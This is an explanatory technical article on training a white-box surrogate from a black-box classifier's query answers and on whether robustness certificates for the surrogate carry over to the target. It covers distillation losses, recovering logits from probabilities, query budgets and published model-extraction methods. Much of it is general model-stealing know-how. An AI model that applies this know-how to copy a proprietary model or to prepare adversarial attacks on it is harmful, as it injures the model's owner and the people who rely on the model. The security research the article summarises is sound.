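# Distilling a black-box classifier into a white-box surrogate, and whether robustness certificates carry over

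## Black-box classifiers, surrogates and robustness certificates

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as an image, one label from a fixed list. Customers of many commercial classifiers send inputs and receive answers through an interface, while the company keeps the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training) private. Such a classifier is a black box to anyone outside the company. An outsider can send it many inputs, record the answers and train a second model to reproduce them. This second model is a white box to the outsider, who holds its weights. The original is the *target* (T), and the imitation is the *surrogate* (A).

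Some kinds of analysis require a model's weights. One is the robustness certificate, a proof that no sufficiently small change to a given input alters the label the model assigns. A researcher who cannot certify the target can certify the surrogate instead. The proof then applies to the surrogate, and whether it implies anything about the target depends on how closely the two models agree, and on which inputs.

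### What a query returns

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) described a market in which some providers charged for each query and returned a confidence value with the prediction. The price per query, or a cap on the number of queries, sets the outsider's query budget, which is the number of inputs they can send.

The output a user receives depends on which stage of the classifier's computation the provider exposes. A neural classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities, giving class i the probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The class with the highest probability becomes the label. For example, if three classes have logits 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the label is the first class. An interface may return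 the logits, the full vector of probabilities (a soft label) or only the top class (a hard label).

Converting logits to probabilities loses only a constant shared by all the logits, so adding 10 to each of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Converting to a hard label discards everything except which class scored highest. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give the same label as 2.1, 2 and 1, although the margin, the top score minus the runner-up's, is 2 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Someone who sees only hard labels cannot tell a narrow decision from a clear one without querying nearby inputs.

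According to *Army of Thieves* (2023), imitation methods that use the complete probability vector perform far better than those that see only the top label (the hard label), but the hard-label setting is closer to real interfaces, which often return nothing else. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) also reports better surrogates from soft labels than from hard ones. Some interfaces restrict the input as well. *Label Forensics* (2025) considers a text classifier that accepts only natural-language sentences and returns only hard labels. Much of the theory below requires adding a little numerical noise to the input, which has no direct meaning for a sentence. The standard case is images, which are arrays of numbers.

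### Who wants a surrogate

Auditors are one group that uses surrogates. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model used only queries to examine clinical models that had planted flaws. Its surrogates' log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a predicted risk p) differed from the audited models' by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's surrogates. At a predicted risk of 50%, an error of 0.126 moves the risk by about three percentage points. Whether that matters depends on the flaw the auditor is looking for.

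A client may want a third party to protect its model against manipulated inputs but refuse to hand over the weights or training data. *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents DUCD, a method for this situation in which the defender distils the target model into a surrogate and certifies the surrogate. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) considers a similar case, in which a customer of a public vision service likes its accuracy on clean images and also wants robust predictions, but has no access to the underlying model.

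*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) divides attackers who copy a model into two groups. Thieves want the model's economic value, so they need only a copy that performs the task well, even if it corrects the original's mistakes. Attackers on reconnaissance want a white-box copy on which to prepare further attacks, so their copy must repeat those mistakes. Certification also requires a copy that repeats the mistakes, because it concerns how the target behaves on slightly altered inputs, whether or not that behaviour is correct.

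The copy is usually trained by knowledge distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* to compress a large model, or an average of several, into a small one. The small model learns to match the large model's probabilities on a transfer set, a collection of inputs that need no true labels. These probabilities hold information that the top label lacks. For example, a picture of a BMW has a tiny probability of being classified as a garbage truck, but a far larger one than of being classified as a carrot. Since such small probabilities barely affect the training loss, Hinton and colleagues divide the logits of both models by a constant above 1, the temperature, which flattens the distribution and gives the small probabilities more influence. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors, and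 a smaller network made 146 with ordinary training but 74 when it also learned to match the large network's softened outputs. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had earlier matched the logits directly, and Hinton and colleagues show that distillation at a very high temperature is equivalent to this if the logits for each input average to zero. In all this work the trainer owned the large model. When the target is behind an interface, the trainer can still apply a temperature if the interface returns exact probabilities, because their logarithms equal the logits up to a constant, but not if it returns only hard labels.

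### Adversarial examples and certificates

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier's label changes. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, lists the three common measures of the size of that change: the ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the input's values, the ℓ₂ norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ₂ change of 1.0 could turn one value from black to white or shift a hundred values by 0.1 each.

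One way to measure a classifier's robustness is to attack it and report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly. A weak attack overestimates robustness, and Salman and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke most of the defences that had been tested this way. The alternative is a certificate, which guarantees that the label is constant within a stated distance of the input, called the certified radius. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At a given radius, the classifier's true accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between its certified accuracy and its measured robust accuracy.

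A deterministic certificate comes from an optimisation problem. For the predicted class y and each rival class y′, the problem is to find the smallest value of the score of y minus the score of y′ within the ball of radius r around the input. If this minimum is positive for every rival, no point in the ball has a different label. Li, Xie and Li explain that solving the problem exactly is NP-complete for the usual networks, so many tools compute a lower bound on the minimum instead. These tools scale further but sometimes fail to certify an input that is robust. In Li, Xie and Li's table of methods, exact verification reaches networks for CIFAR-10 (colour images of 32 by 32 pixels), and the bounding methods reach networks for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

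Both approaches need the network itself, because they trace how a set of inputs passes through its layers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the annual competition of such tools, which supplies every network in a standard file format, ONNX. Queries cannot replace access to the network, because a finite number of them leaves almost all of the ball untested. Without the weights, or some bound derived from them, we cannot rule out that the label changes between two tested points.

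### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the need for weights by turning any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. Given an input x, g runs f on many copies of x, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every number, and returns the label that f gives most often.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for g. Let p be the probability that f gives the top label c to a noisy copy of x. If p > 1/2, then g(x + δ) = c for every change δ with

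‖δ‖₂ < R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) about 2, so a classifier that keeps its label on 97.7% of noisy copies earns a radius of roughly two noise standard deviations. A more general form of the theorem uses the runner-up's probability q as well and gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which reduces to the simpler formula when q = 1 − p.

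Moving the input from x to x + δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The proof assumes only that f returns c on a share p of the original cloud, and considers the classifier that would then lose c fastest as the cloud moves. This classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with c on the side the cloud moves away from. After the move, it returns c with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other f with the same p returns c at least as often.

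The argument depends on no property of f except p. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the model-agnostic or "black-box" property of smoothing. Hard labels are enough because the procedure only counts them.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues bound it by sampling. Their procedure draws a small batch of noisy copies (100 in their experiments) to guess the top label. It then draws a fresh, larger batch of n copies, counts how many receive that label, and computes a lower confidence bound on p that fails with probability at most α. Reusing the first batch would tend to overestimate p, because the label was chosen for being frequent in that batch. If the bound exceeds 1/2, the procedure uses it in place of p in the formula; otherwise it abstains. With probability at least 1 − α over the sampling, any radius that the procedure returns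 is valid.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, and 990 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the label "cat". The observed share is 0.99, and if that were the true p, the radius would be 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) lower bound is only 0.976, however, for which Φ⁻¹ is 1.98, and the certified radius comes to 0.49. The same calculation for other counts shows the effect of the sample size:

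| Noisy copies | Copies labelled "cat" | Lower bound on p | Certified ℓ₂ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 0.976 | 0.49 |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 0.989 | 0.57 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

When all n copies agree, the bound is α^(1/n), which approaches 1 slowly as n grows. Agreement among 100,000 copies certifies a radius of 3.8σ, and certifying 4σ would take about 218,000. These limits apply even to a classifier that returns the same label for every input.

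Cohen and colleagues used n = 100,000 and certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 images of that test set this way takes over 1,500 hours of GPU time. Cohen and colleagues had also trained their base classifier on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) identifies the frequent need for such training and the computation required for sampling as the two main practical obstacles to smoothing. An ordinary classifier has not been trained on such noise and often mislabels noisy images, which keeps p low. When Salman and colleagues applied smoothing alone to a standard ImageNet network, its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 4%. They raised this to 31% by placing a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of the classifier,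 which they treated as a black box.

### Three claims that a certificate might support

Suppose now that someone has distilled a target T into a surrogate A and obtained a certificate of radius r at an input x. The certificate might support any of these claims:

- The surrogate claim: the label of A, or of a smoothed version of A, is constant within r of x.
- The smoothed-target claim: the label of the smoothed classifier built from T is constant within some radius of x.
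- The target claim: the label of T itself is constant within some radius of x.

The certificate alone establishes the surrogate claim. That claim is enough for a defender who intends to run the surrogate in place of the target, though users then get the surrogate's answers, including its mistakes.

The smoothed-target claim requires evidence about how T labels noisy copies of x. Sampling can provide it, because the claim is about a probability. If A and T rarely give different labels under the noise, T's top-label probability cannot be far below A's. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem of this kind for networks and their compressed versions. Agreement on clean test images does not show how often the labels differ under noise. The guarantee also covers only users who run the smoothed classifier, which needs many queries for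 every prediction. With 100 noisy copies per prediction, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of inputs, and with 10,000 it abstained on 1%.

The target claim is much harder to support, since a single point in the ball with a different label refutes it. A target could agree with its surrogate everywhere except in a ball of radius 0.001 centred somewhere within 0.4 of x. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, that exception fills about 10⁻⁸²⁹¹ of a ball of radius 0.5, so no realistic number of random samples would hit it. The surrogate's certificate is correct and the smoothed target is robust, yet T has an adversarial example close to x. This case is artificial, but Salman and colleagues remark that adversarial noise may lie in an obscure subspace of the inputs that is hard to find by computation. They also say that their own procedure makes a new classifier robust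 and leaves the old one unchanged. The smoothed classifier's certificate does hold for f itself when f is a linear classifier with two classes. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing then leaves the labels unchanged, and that the certified radius (given the exact p) equals the true distance to the boundary. For a deep network behind an interface, evidence for the target claim has to cover every point of the ball, through either a uniform bound on the difference between the two models' scores or recovery of the weights.

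### What smoothing already provides without a surrogate

Since smoothing needs only labels, anyone with query access can establish the smoothed-target claim directly. Salman and colleagues did so for four commercial services, from Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon Web Services and Clarifai. They sent 100 noisy copies of each of 100 ImageNet images at σ = 0.25, with and without a denoiser in front. They used no surrogate of any service for the certification, although they had trained one of the denoisers using freely available classifiers as stand-ins. Their budget limited them to 100 copies per image, and as the table shows, 100 unanimous answers certify a radius of at most 0.38 at α = 0.001.

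A surrogate therefore has to offer something that direct smoothing lacks. It might save queries. Certifying 500 images with 100,000 noisy copies each would take 50 million queries, whereas a trained surrogate can classify noisy copies without querying the target. It also makes deterministic certificates possible, including ones in the ℓ∞ norm, where smoothing with Gaussian noise is weak. An ℓ₂ radius of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees the label only against changes of up to 0.009 per pixel value, or about 2 steps on the usual scale of 255. The surrogate's gradients can also guide a search for adversarial examples. But a surrogate cannot make up for a target that handles noise badly. If T keeps its top label on 60% of the noisy copies and A does so on 95%, the two must disagree on at least 35% of them, and A's large radius does not carry over.

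Fairness auditing offers a precedent for computing a certificate without the surrogate. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) certifies an interval for the disparity in a black-box model's performance between groups of people. Its surrogate reproduced the disparity reliably only after roughly 500 to 750 queries, a significant part of the whole budget, so the paper computes the certificate from the queried scores alone. Certifying robustness takes far more queries, since at 100,000 noisy copies per input, 750 would not certify even one image. A surrogate therefore has far more room to save queries, as long as checking its agreement with the target on noisy inputs does not use up the savings.

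## The loss that aligns the surrogate with the target

Distillation repeats one training step many times. The trainer sends an input x to the target and stores the answer, and the surrogate computes its own output for x. A loss function measures the difference between the two, and gradient descent adjusts the surrogate's weights slightly to reduce the loss. This update needs no gradient from the target, because the stored answer does not depend on the surrogate's weights. The trainer can reuse stored answers in later passes over the data instead of querying the target again.

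Li and colleagues state the goal of this stage of DUCD as the least possible label disagreement, meaning the probability that the two models choose different top classes:

minimise P[argmax T(x) ≠ argmax A(x)] over the surrogate's weights.

The loss they actually train with is a different quantity. If the target's logits for x are t₁, …, t_K and the surrogate's are a₁, …, a_K, the loss is

|t₁ − a₁| + |t₂ − a₂| + … + |t_K − a_K|,

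the sum over the classes of the absolute difference in logits. It is a target-aligning loss, which means that it penalises differences between the surrogate's outputs and the target's. Training stops when the query budget runs out.

Gradient descent cannot minimise label disagreement directly. On a single input the disagreement is either 0 or 1, and a tiny change to the weights almost never alters which logit is largest. The gradient is therefore zero at almost every setting of the weights, even when the surrogate mislabels half its inputs. Training requires a loss that varies continuously with the logits and is smallest when the two models match. Several losses meet this description, and if any of them reached zero on every input, the labels would always agree. Training always stops short of that, so the choice of loss affects which inputs and classes the surrogate matches best.

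### Four losses and their gradients

The usual loss in distillation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' class probabilities, Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ), where Pᵢ is the target's probability for class i and Qᵢ is the surrogate's. Squared error on the logits is Σᵢ (tᵢ − aᵢ)², where tᵢ and aᵢ are the target's and surrogate's logits. When the target returns only a label y, the standard choice is cross-entropy, −log Q_y, which treats the target's label as the true label.

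Ordinary distillation often adds a cross-entropy term for the true label, as in the formula in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (Shao, Yi et al., 2021). A surrogate's trainer has good reason to omit this term, because it pulls the surrogate towards the correct answer even where the target is wrong, and because many useful query images belong to none of the target's classes. The paper's own method also adds a term that matches the two models' input gradients, but queries do not return the target's gradients.

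The losses differ most in the size of their gradients when the target is confident. Suppose the target's logits for an input are (10, 0, 0) and the surrogate's are (6, 0, 0), so the top class has a probability of 0.9999 under the target and 0.9951 under the surrogate. The table shows the gradient of each loss with respect to the surrogate's logit for class k, and its value for the top class in this example. A negative gradient means gradient descent raises the logit.

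| Loss | Gradient on aₖ | Top class in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | sign(aₖ − tₖ) | −1 |
| Squared error | 2(aₖ − tₖ) | −8 |
| KL divergence | Qₖ − Pₖ | −0.0048 |
| Cross-entropy on the hard label | Qₖ − 1 if k = y, otherwise Qₖ | −0.0049 |

A gradient step with a learning rate of 1, applied directly to the logits, would move the surrogate's top logit from 6 to 7 under the absolute difference, but only from 6 to 6.005 under KL divergence. The KL step is tiny because the two probability vectors nearly coincide, even though the logit is still wrong by 4. If the surrogate's top logit reached 9.9, the KL gradient would drop to about 0.00001 and the squared-error gradient to 0.2, while the absolute-difference gradient would still be 1. Because this gradient does not shrink as the surrogate approaches the target, the logits jump back and forth across the right values unless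 the trainer lowers the learning rate.

Dividing both models' logits by a temperature τ changes the gradient considerably. Trainers who do this usually also multiply the KL loss by τ², because the gradients would otherwise shrink as τ grows. With both changes, the gradient on the top logit in the example is −0.67 at τ = 4. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, derive the gradient at both extremes of temperature. As τ grows without limit, the gradient for class k approaches (eₖ − ē)/K, where eₖ = aₖ − tₖ is the error in that logit and ē is the average error over the K classes. In the example, this limit is −0.89. Up to a constant factor, it is the gradient of squared error after subtracting the average error. Hinton and colleagues showed the equivalence with logit matching for the case in which that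 average is zero. As τ approaches 0, the gradient (suitably rescaled) is zero whenever the two models choose the same class. When they disagree, training lowers the logit of the surrogate's chosen class and raises the logit of the target's. KL divergence at a very low temperature is therefore close to the label-disagreement goal that DUCD states.

### What this means for margins

In the example, the target and surrogate assign the same label, but the target's margin is 10 and the surrogate's is 6. KL divergence at temperature 1 is barely sensitive to this difference. It is 0.0045 when the target's top logit is 10, and would be 0.0049 if that logit were 20 or 200.

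The absolute-difference loss does control the margin, because the gap between any two of the target's logits differs from the same gap in the surrogate by at most the loss at that input. So if the loss at x is smaller than the surrogate's margin at x, the two models give x the same label. This guarantees agreement only at inputs where the trainer has measured the loss, whereas a certificate also covers all the unmeasured points around x.

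One argument for KL divergence is that it gives more weight to inputs near a decision boundary, where a small error can change the label. Suppose the target's logits are (2.1, 2, 1) and the surrogate's are (2, 2.1, 1). The labels differ, although no logit is off by more than 0.1. The KL gradient on the target's top class is −0.043, about nine times as large as in the confident example, where the error was 40 times larger. The absolute difference has a gradient of the same size on both inputs. If the surrogate is too small to match the target everywhere, training it with KL may make it agree with the target on more labels, but its margins will be unreliable.

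How much the margins matter depends on what the surrogate is for. Multiplying all of a model's logits by the same positive constant changes every margin but no label and no true robust radius, so a surrogate with a margin of 6 instead of 10 is not necessarily less robust than its target. Randomized smoothing counts predicted labels and doesn't use margins. But a deterministic certificate on the surrogate depends on its margins throughout a ball, so carrying it over to the target requires knowing how far the two models' logits differ there.

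### Recovering logits from probabilities

Most interfaces that return scores return probabilities, but the absolute-difference loss needs logits. The log-probabilities equal the logits minus log(exp t₁ + … + exp t_K), an unknown term that is the same for every class but varies between inputs. Subtracting the average log-probability removes this term and leaves each logit minus the average logit. For example, the logits (4, 2, 1) give log-probabilities of about (−0.17, −2.17, −3.17), which become (1.67, −0.33, −1.33) after centring. Subtracting the average logit, 2.33, from the original logits gives the same three numbers.

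Losing the average logit does not affect labels or margins, since both depend only on differences between logits. In many networks, the average is almost zero anyway. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) reports average logits within about 0.00002 of zero for three image classifiers of different architectures. The likely reason is that the cross-entropy gradient sums to zero over the classes, so ordinary training never pushes the average logit up or down, while weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) shrinks whatever average the last layer had at the start. *MEGEX* (2021) describes the same recovery as an inverse of the softmax function under the assumption that the logits sum to zero.

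Centring still matters for training because a shift changes the absolute-difference loss. If the trainer skips centring, the surrogate has to reproduce the shift for each input as well as the differences between classes. Truong and colleagues measured an average error of 3.9 to 5.0 per logit in uncentred log-probabilities, as large as the logits themselves.

### Where the loss came from

DUCD's goal and loss have the same form as those of Truong and colleagues, who copied classifiers without using any of the classifiers' training data. They credit Fang and colleagues, who had earlier worked on data-free distillation, with finding that the absolute difference keeps gradients from vanishing. Truong and colleagues train a generator and the surrogate against each other. The generator produces images on which the surrogate and target disagree as much as possible, and the surrogate learns to match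 the target on those images.

They compared losses with everything else in the method held fixed. The figures are test accuracies in per cent, on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries and on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) with 2 million:

| Dataset | Target | Absolute difference, centred | Absolute difference, uncentred | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 88.1 | 73.2 | 76.7 |
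| SVHN | 96.2 | 95.2 | 94.4 | 84.7 |

The absolute difference beat KL divergence by more than 10 points on both datasets. But Truong and colleagues' explanation does not transfer directly to DUCD, because it concerns a generator trained on the loss. DUCD trains no such generator and queries the target with images from an existing dataset. A generator can only improve if the loss has a usable gradient with respect to the *image*. When the two models' outputs nearly match, this gradient is roughly a sum over classes in which each term contains the difference between the models' own gradients for that class. KL divergence multiplies each term by a factor that tends to zero, whereas the absolute difference multiplies it by +1 or −1. Truong and colleagues observed the predicted decay during training, though they say they cannot prove the claim rigorously without further assumptions. The small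 gradients in the (6, 0, 0) example are with respect to the surrogate's own logits, so they are a separate reason to prefer the absolute difference.

The comparison also doesn't show how well a better-tuned KL loss could do. Truong and colleagues write the KL loss without a temperature. In their reproduction, MAZE, another method that uses KL divergence, reached 91.1% on SVHN, compared with 84.7% for their own KL variant, but only 45.6% on CIFAR-10.

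Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a generator that learns to produce varied images resembling a set of synthetic pictures and does not depend on the disagreement between the two models. The surrogate reached 91.24% with the absolute-difference loss and 88.40% with KL divergence. The gap fell from 11 points to 3, which would be consistent with most of the original gap arising in the generator, though the two methods also differ in other ways. *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024) later adopted both the absolute-difference loss and the centring of log-probabilities.

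### Comparisons in ordinary distillation

Experiments without a generator show how the loss affects the surrogate alone. Kim and colleagues trained small networks solely on the outputs of a larger one. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, their smallest network reached a test accuracy of 72.90% with KL divergence at temperature 1, 75.15% at temperature 20 and 75.54% with squared error on the logits. KL divergence at a high temperature therefore gave most of the benefit of matching logits. *Freshness-Aware Constrained Sensing-Aided Beam Prediction with Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a paper on wireless communication, argues for squared error on the more practical ground that it has no temperature to tune.

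The ranking reversed on ImageNet. KL divergence at temperature 20 gave 77.52% accuracy, while squared error gave 75.84%, less than the 76.28% the same network reached without a teacher. This may be because squared error, like the absolute difference, gives all 1,000 of ImageNet's logits the same weight, although only a few classes are plausible for any one image. DUCD's experiments use datasets with ten classes, so they are weak evidence that its loss would work as well for a target with a thousand.

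Kim and colleagues also tested a poorly trained teacher, with a training accuracy of 53.77%. With this teacher, squared error gave the worst student, at 49.20%, and KL divergence at temperature 0.5 gave the best, at 52.07%. They conclude that matching logits passes on more of a bad teacher's errors. This may be an advantage for a surrogate, which should reproduce the target's errors. Accuracy on the true labels cannot establish which loss copies the target most faithfully, but nearly all the published comparisons of losses, including those by Truong and colleagues and by Sanyal and colleagues, report accuracy.

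*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) offers a more relevant comparison because it measures how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's. On all three of its datasets, students trained on absolute or squared logit differences ended with logits closer to the teacher's than students trained on KL divergence. On two of the datasets, their logit distance was up to ten times smaller, and they also had lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it. Training on KL divergence therefore probably ran into an optimisation problem, and the vanishing gradient in the worked example is an obvious candidate. This is the best evidence for DUCD's choice of loss, although it comes from students whose trainers owned the teacher, and it measures closeness on the datasets' own inputs rather than on noisy or adversarial ones.

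### Hard labels and rounded probabilities

Li and colleagues allow DUCD's target to return either a label or logits, but their loss requires logits, or probabilities precise enough to recover them. With hard labels alone, the trainer must use cross-entropy, whose gradient contains no information about the target's confidence. Suppose the target's logits are (2.1, 2, 1) and the surrogate already matches them exactly. The other three losses have a gradient of zero here (or, for the absolute difference, a minimum with no unique gradient). The cross-entropy gradient on the top logit is 0.447 − 1 = −0.553, so the next step moves the surrogate away from the target. On an input with a fixed hard label, cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, even past the target's margin. The surrogate's margins then depend on its architecture, the length of training and the other inputs in the dataset.

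More queries cannot fully repair this. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) notes that multiplying all the logits by a common positive number, or adding the same affine function of the input to each, preserves every label. Knowing the target's label at every possible input would therefore not reveal the scale of its logits, although it would completely determine the decision boundary.

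The drop in accuracy from using hard labels instead of probabilities varies. In experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, surrogates of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 84.51% with hard labels and 91.24% with probabilities when the generator started from synthetic shapes. When it started from photographs of 40 unrelated classes, they reached 92.06% and 93.96%. The runs with probabilities used 20 million queries and those with hard labels used 8 million, so the type of output may not explain the whole gap, although hard-label accuracy had levelled off by 8 million queries in a related test. *StolenLoRA* (2025) copies models adapted from a public pre-trained network. When the surrogate started from the same public network as the target, its accuracy on a dataset of bird species fell from 75.35% with probabilities to 67.00% with hard labels. With a different starting network, the effect was inconsistent,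 and hard labels sometimes did better, perhaps because they prevented overfitting. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that copying from labels alone can still work with more queries.

Rounded probabilities fall between the two. When the target is confident, the runner-up's probability is about e^(−m), where m is the margin, and rounding to d decimal places turns it into zero once m exceeds roughly 2.3d + 0.7. An interface that returns two decimals gives 1.00 for the top class and 0.00 for the rest at every margin above about 5.3. With four decimals the limit is 9.9, just below the margin of the target with logits (10, 0, 0). The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the trainer has to replace the zeros with some small number, and that choice sets the margin the surrogate learns. Below the limit, the margin can be recovered roughly but usably. A runner-up reported as 0.01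 could have any probability from 0.005 to 0.015, so its logit is uncertain by 1.1. Full floating-point precision largely avoids the problem because very small numbers keep their significant digits.

Rounding the target's probabilities removes margin information mainly where the target is confident, and leaves it mostly intact near the decision boundary, where the top probabilities are close together. A trainer who sees only rounded probabilities can still learn where the boundary lies if enough queries fall near it.

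## Which inputs to query, and how agreement is measured

The training loss compares the surrogate with the target only at the queried inputs, so the choice of queries determines where the surrogate learns to imitate the target. A CIFAR-10 classifier accepts any array of 3,072 numbers, but nearly all such arrays look like static. Trainers therefore draw their queries from much narrower sets.

### Where queries come from

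A trainer who can get the target's own training images may start with those, but a large network usually classifies almost all of its training images correctly and confidently, so its outputs on them show few of the mistakes that the surrogate should copy. Fresh images from the same distribution show more. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) split the CIFAR-100 training set in half, trained targets on one half and distilled them on each half separately. Surrogates distilled on the unseen half agreed with the target more often on test images but were less accurate than surrogates distilled on the target's own half. Using both halves gave the best results. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) also used separate images for queries, reserving 20% of each dataset for them, 60% for training the target and 20% for testing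 it.

Many outsiders have no such data and must use similar or unrelated images instead. Knockoff Nets, an extraction method that *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) examines, queries the target with a subset of ImageNet and needs no knowledge of the target's training data, architecture or task. The target assigns probabilities to its classes even when an image belongs to none of them, and the surrogate learns from those probabilities.

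Another option is to generate the queries, as Truong and colleagues do. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), generator methods need millions of queries, whereas Knockoff Nets needs thousands. In the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*, the surrogate's accuracy and its agreement with the target both rose with the query budget, but not by much beyond 10 million queries.

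In active methods, the trainer uses the current surrogate to choose the next queries. An early version starts from a few real images, repeatedly makes small changes computed from the surrogate's derivatives, and asks the target to label the results. *D-ADD* (2025) notes that surrogates made this way are much less accurate than others, because the method aims to approximate the target's decision boundaries rather than reproduce its general performance. This is less of a drawback for certification than for stealing a model, since a certificate depends on where the boundary runs near real images.

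Someone with many unlabelled images can train a surrogate with few queries. Jagielski and colleagues used MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that also trains on guessed labels for images the target has not labelled. With the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 250 queries, their surrogate reached 87.98% test accuracy, compared with 86.51% for ordinary training on 4,000 queried images.

Stated query budgets are not always comparable. *CaBaGe* (2024) found that the code for a rival method, IDEAL, sent the target altered versions of each image, while IDEAL's paper counted them as a single query. On the CIFAR datasets, this made the real budget 162 times the stated one, so a stated 250,000 queries on CIFAR-10 would have been about 40 million.

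### DUCD's query sets

Li and colleagues tested DUCD on ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 targets, which are standard image classifiers named for their number of layers. The surrogate was always a ResNet-18. The budget was 2 million queries on MNIST and SVHN, and 20 million on CIFAR-10.

For CIFAR-10 they compared three sets of query images. The first was the target's own training set. For the second, which they call CIFAR-S, they trained the target on half of that set and queried it with the other half, to simulate a case where the training data are private but similar data are available. The third was CIFAR-10.1, about 2,000 newer images that other researchers had gathered in the style of CIFAR-10, with a slightly different distribution.

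Twenty million queries is 400 per image for the 50,000 training images, or about 10,000 per image for CIFAR-10.1. Repeating a query to a deterministic target yields no new information, so a budget this large is useful only if most queries are altered copies of the images. Li and colleagues do not describe altering them.

They evaluated each surrogate by its accuracy ratio, which is its test accuracy divided by the target's. The table gives their results for the ResNet-34 target in per cent. The last column, which is not in their paper, gives the range of possible disagreement between the surrogate and the target, given their accuracies.

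| Query images | Target accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | Accuracy ratio | Possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training set | 93.15 | 93.01 | 99.84 | 0.14 to 13.84 |
| CIFAR-S | 89.92 | 89.67 | 99.72 | 0.25 to 20.41 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 93.15 | 89.07 | 95.62 | 4.08 to 17.78 |
| SVHN | 91.08 | 89.52 | 98.28 | 1.56 to 19.40 |
| MNIST | 99.65 | 100.00 | 100.35 | 0.35 |

Across the three targets, the ratio was 99.3% to 99.8% with the original training set, 99.0% to 99.7% with CIFAR-S and 94.0% to 95.6% with CIFAR-10.1. Replacing the target's training images with others from the same distribution therefore made little difference to accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute the drop with CIFAR-10.1 to its different distribution, but having fewer distinct images may also explain part of it, since CIFAR-10.1 is less than a tenth the size of the CIFAR-S query set.

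### Why the accuracy ratio is not agreement

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy but misclassify different images. If their accuracies are a and b, the fraction of the test set on which they disagree is between |a − b| and (1 − a) + (1 − b). The minimum occurs when the less accurate model makes all of the other's mistakes, with the same wrong labels, plus some of its own. The maximum occurs when they never misclassify the same image.

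The target's accuracy is 93.15% and the surrogate's is 93.01%, so they misclassify 685 and 699 of the 10,000 test images, respectively. They could disagree on anywhere from 14 to 1,384 images. The surrogate from CIFAR-10.1 has a much lower ratio, but its possible range of disagreement overlaps with this one, so it might be the more faithful copy.

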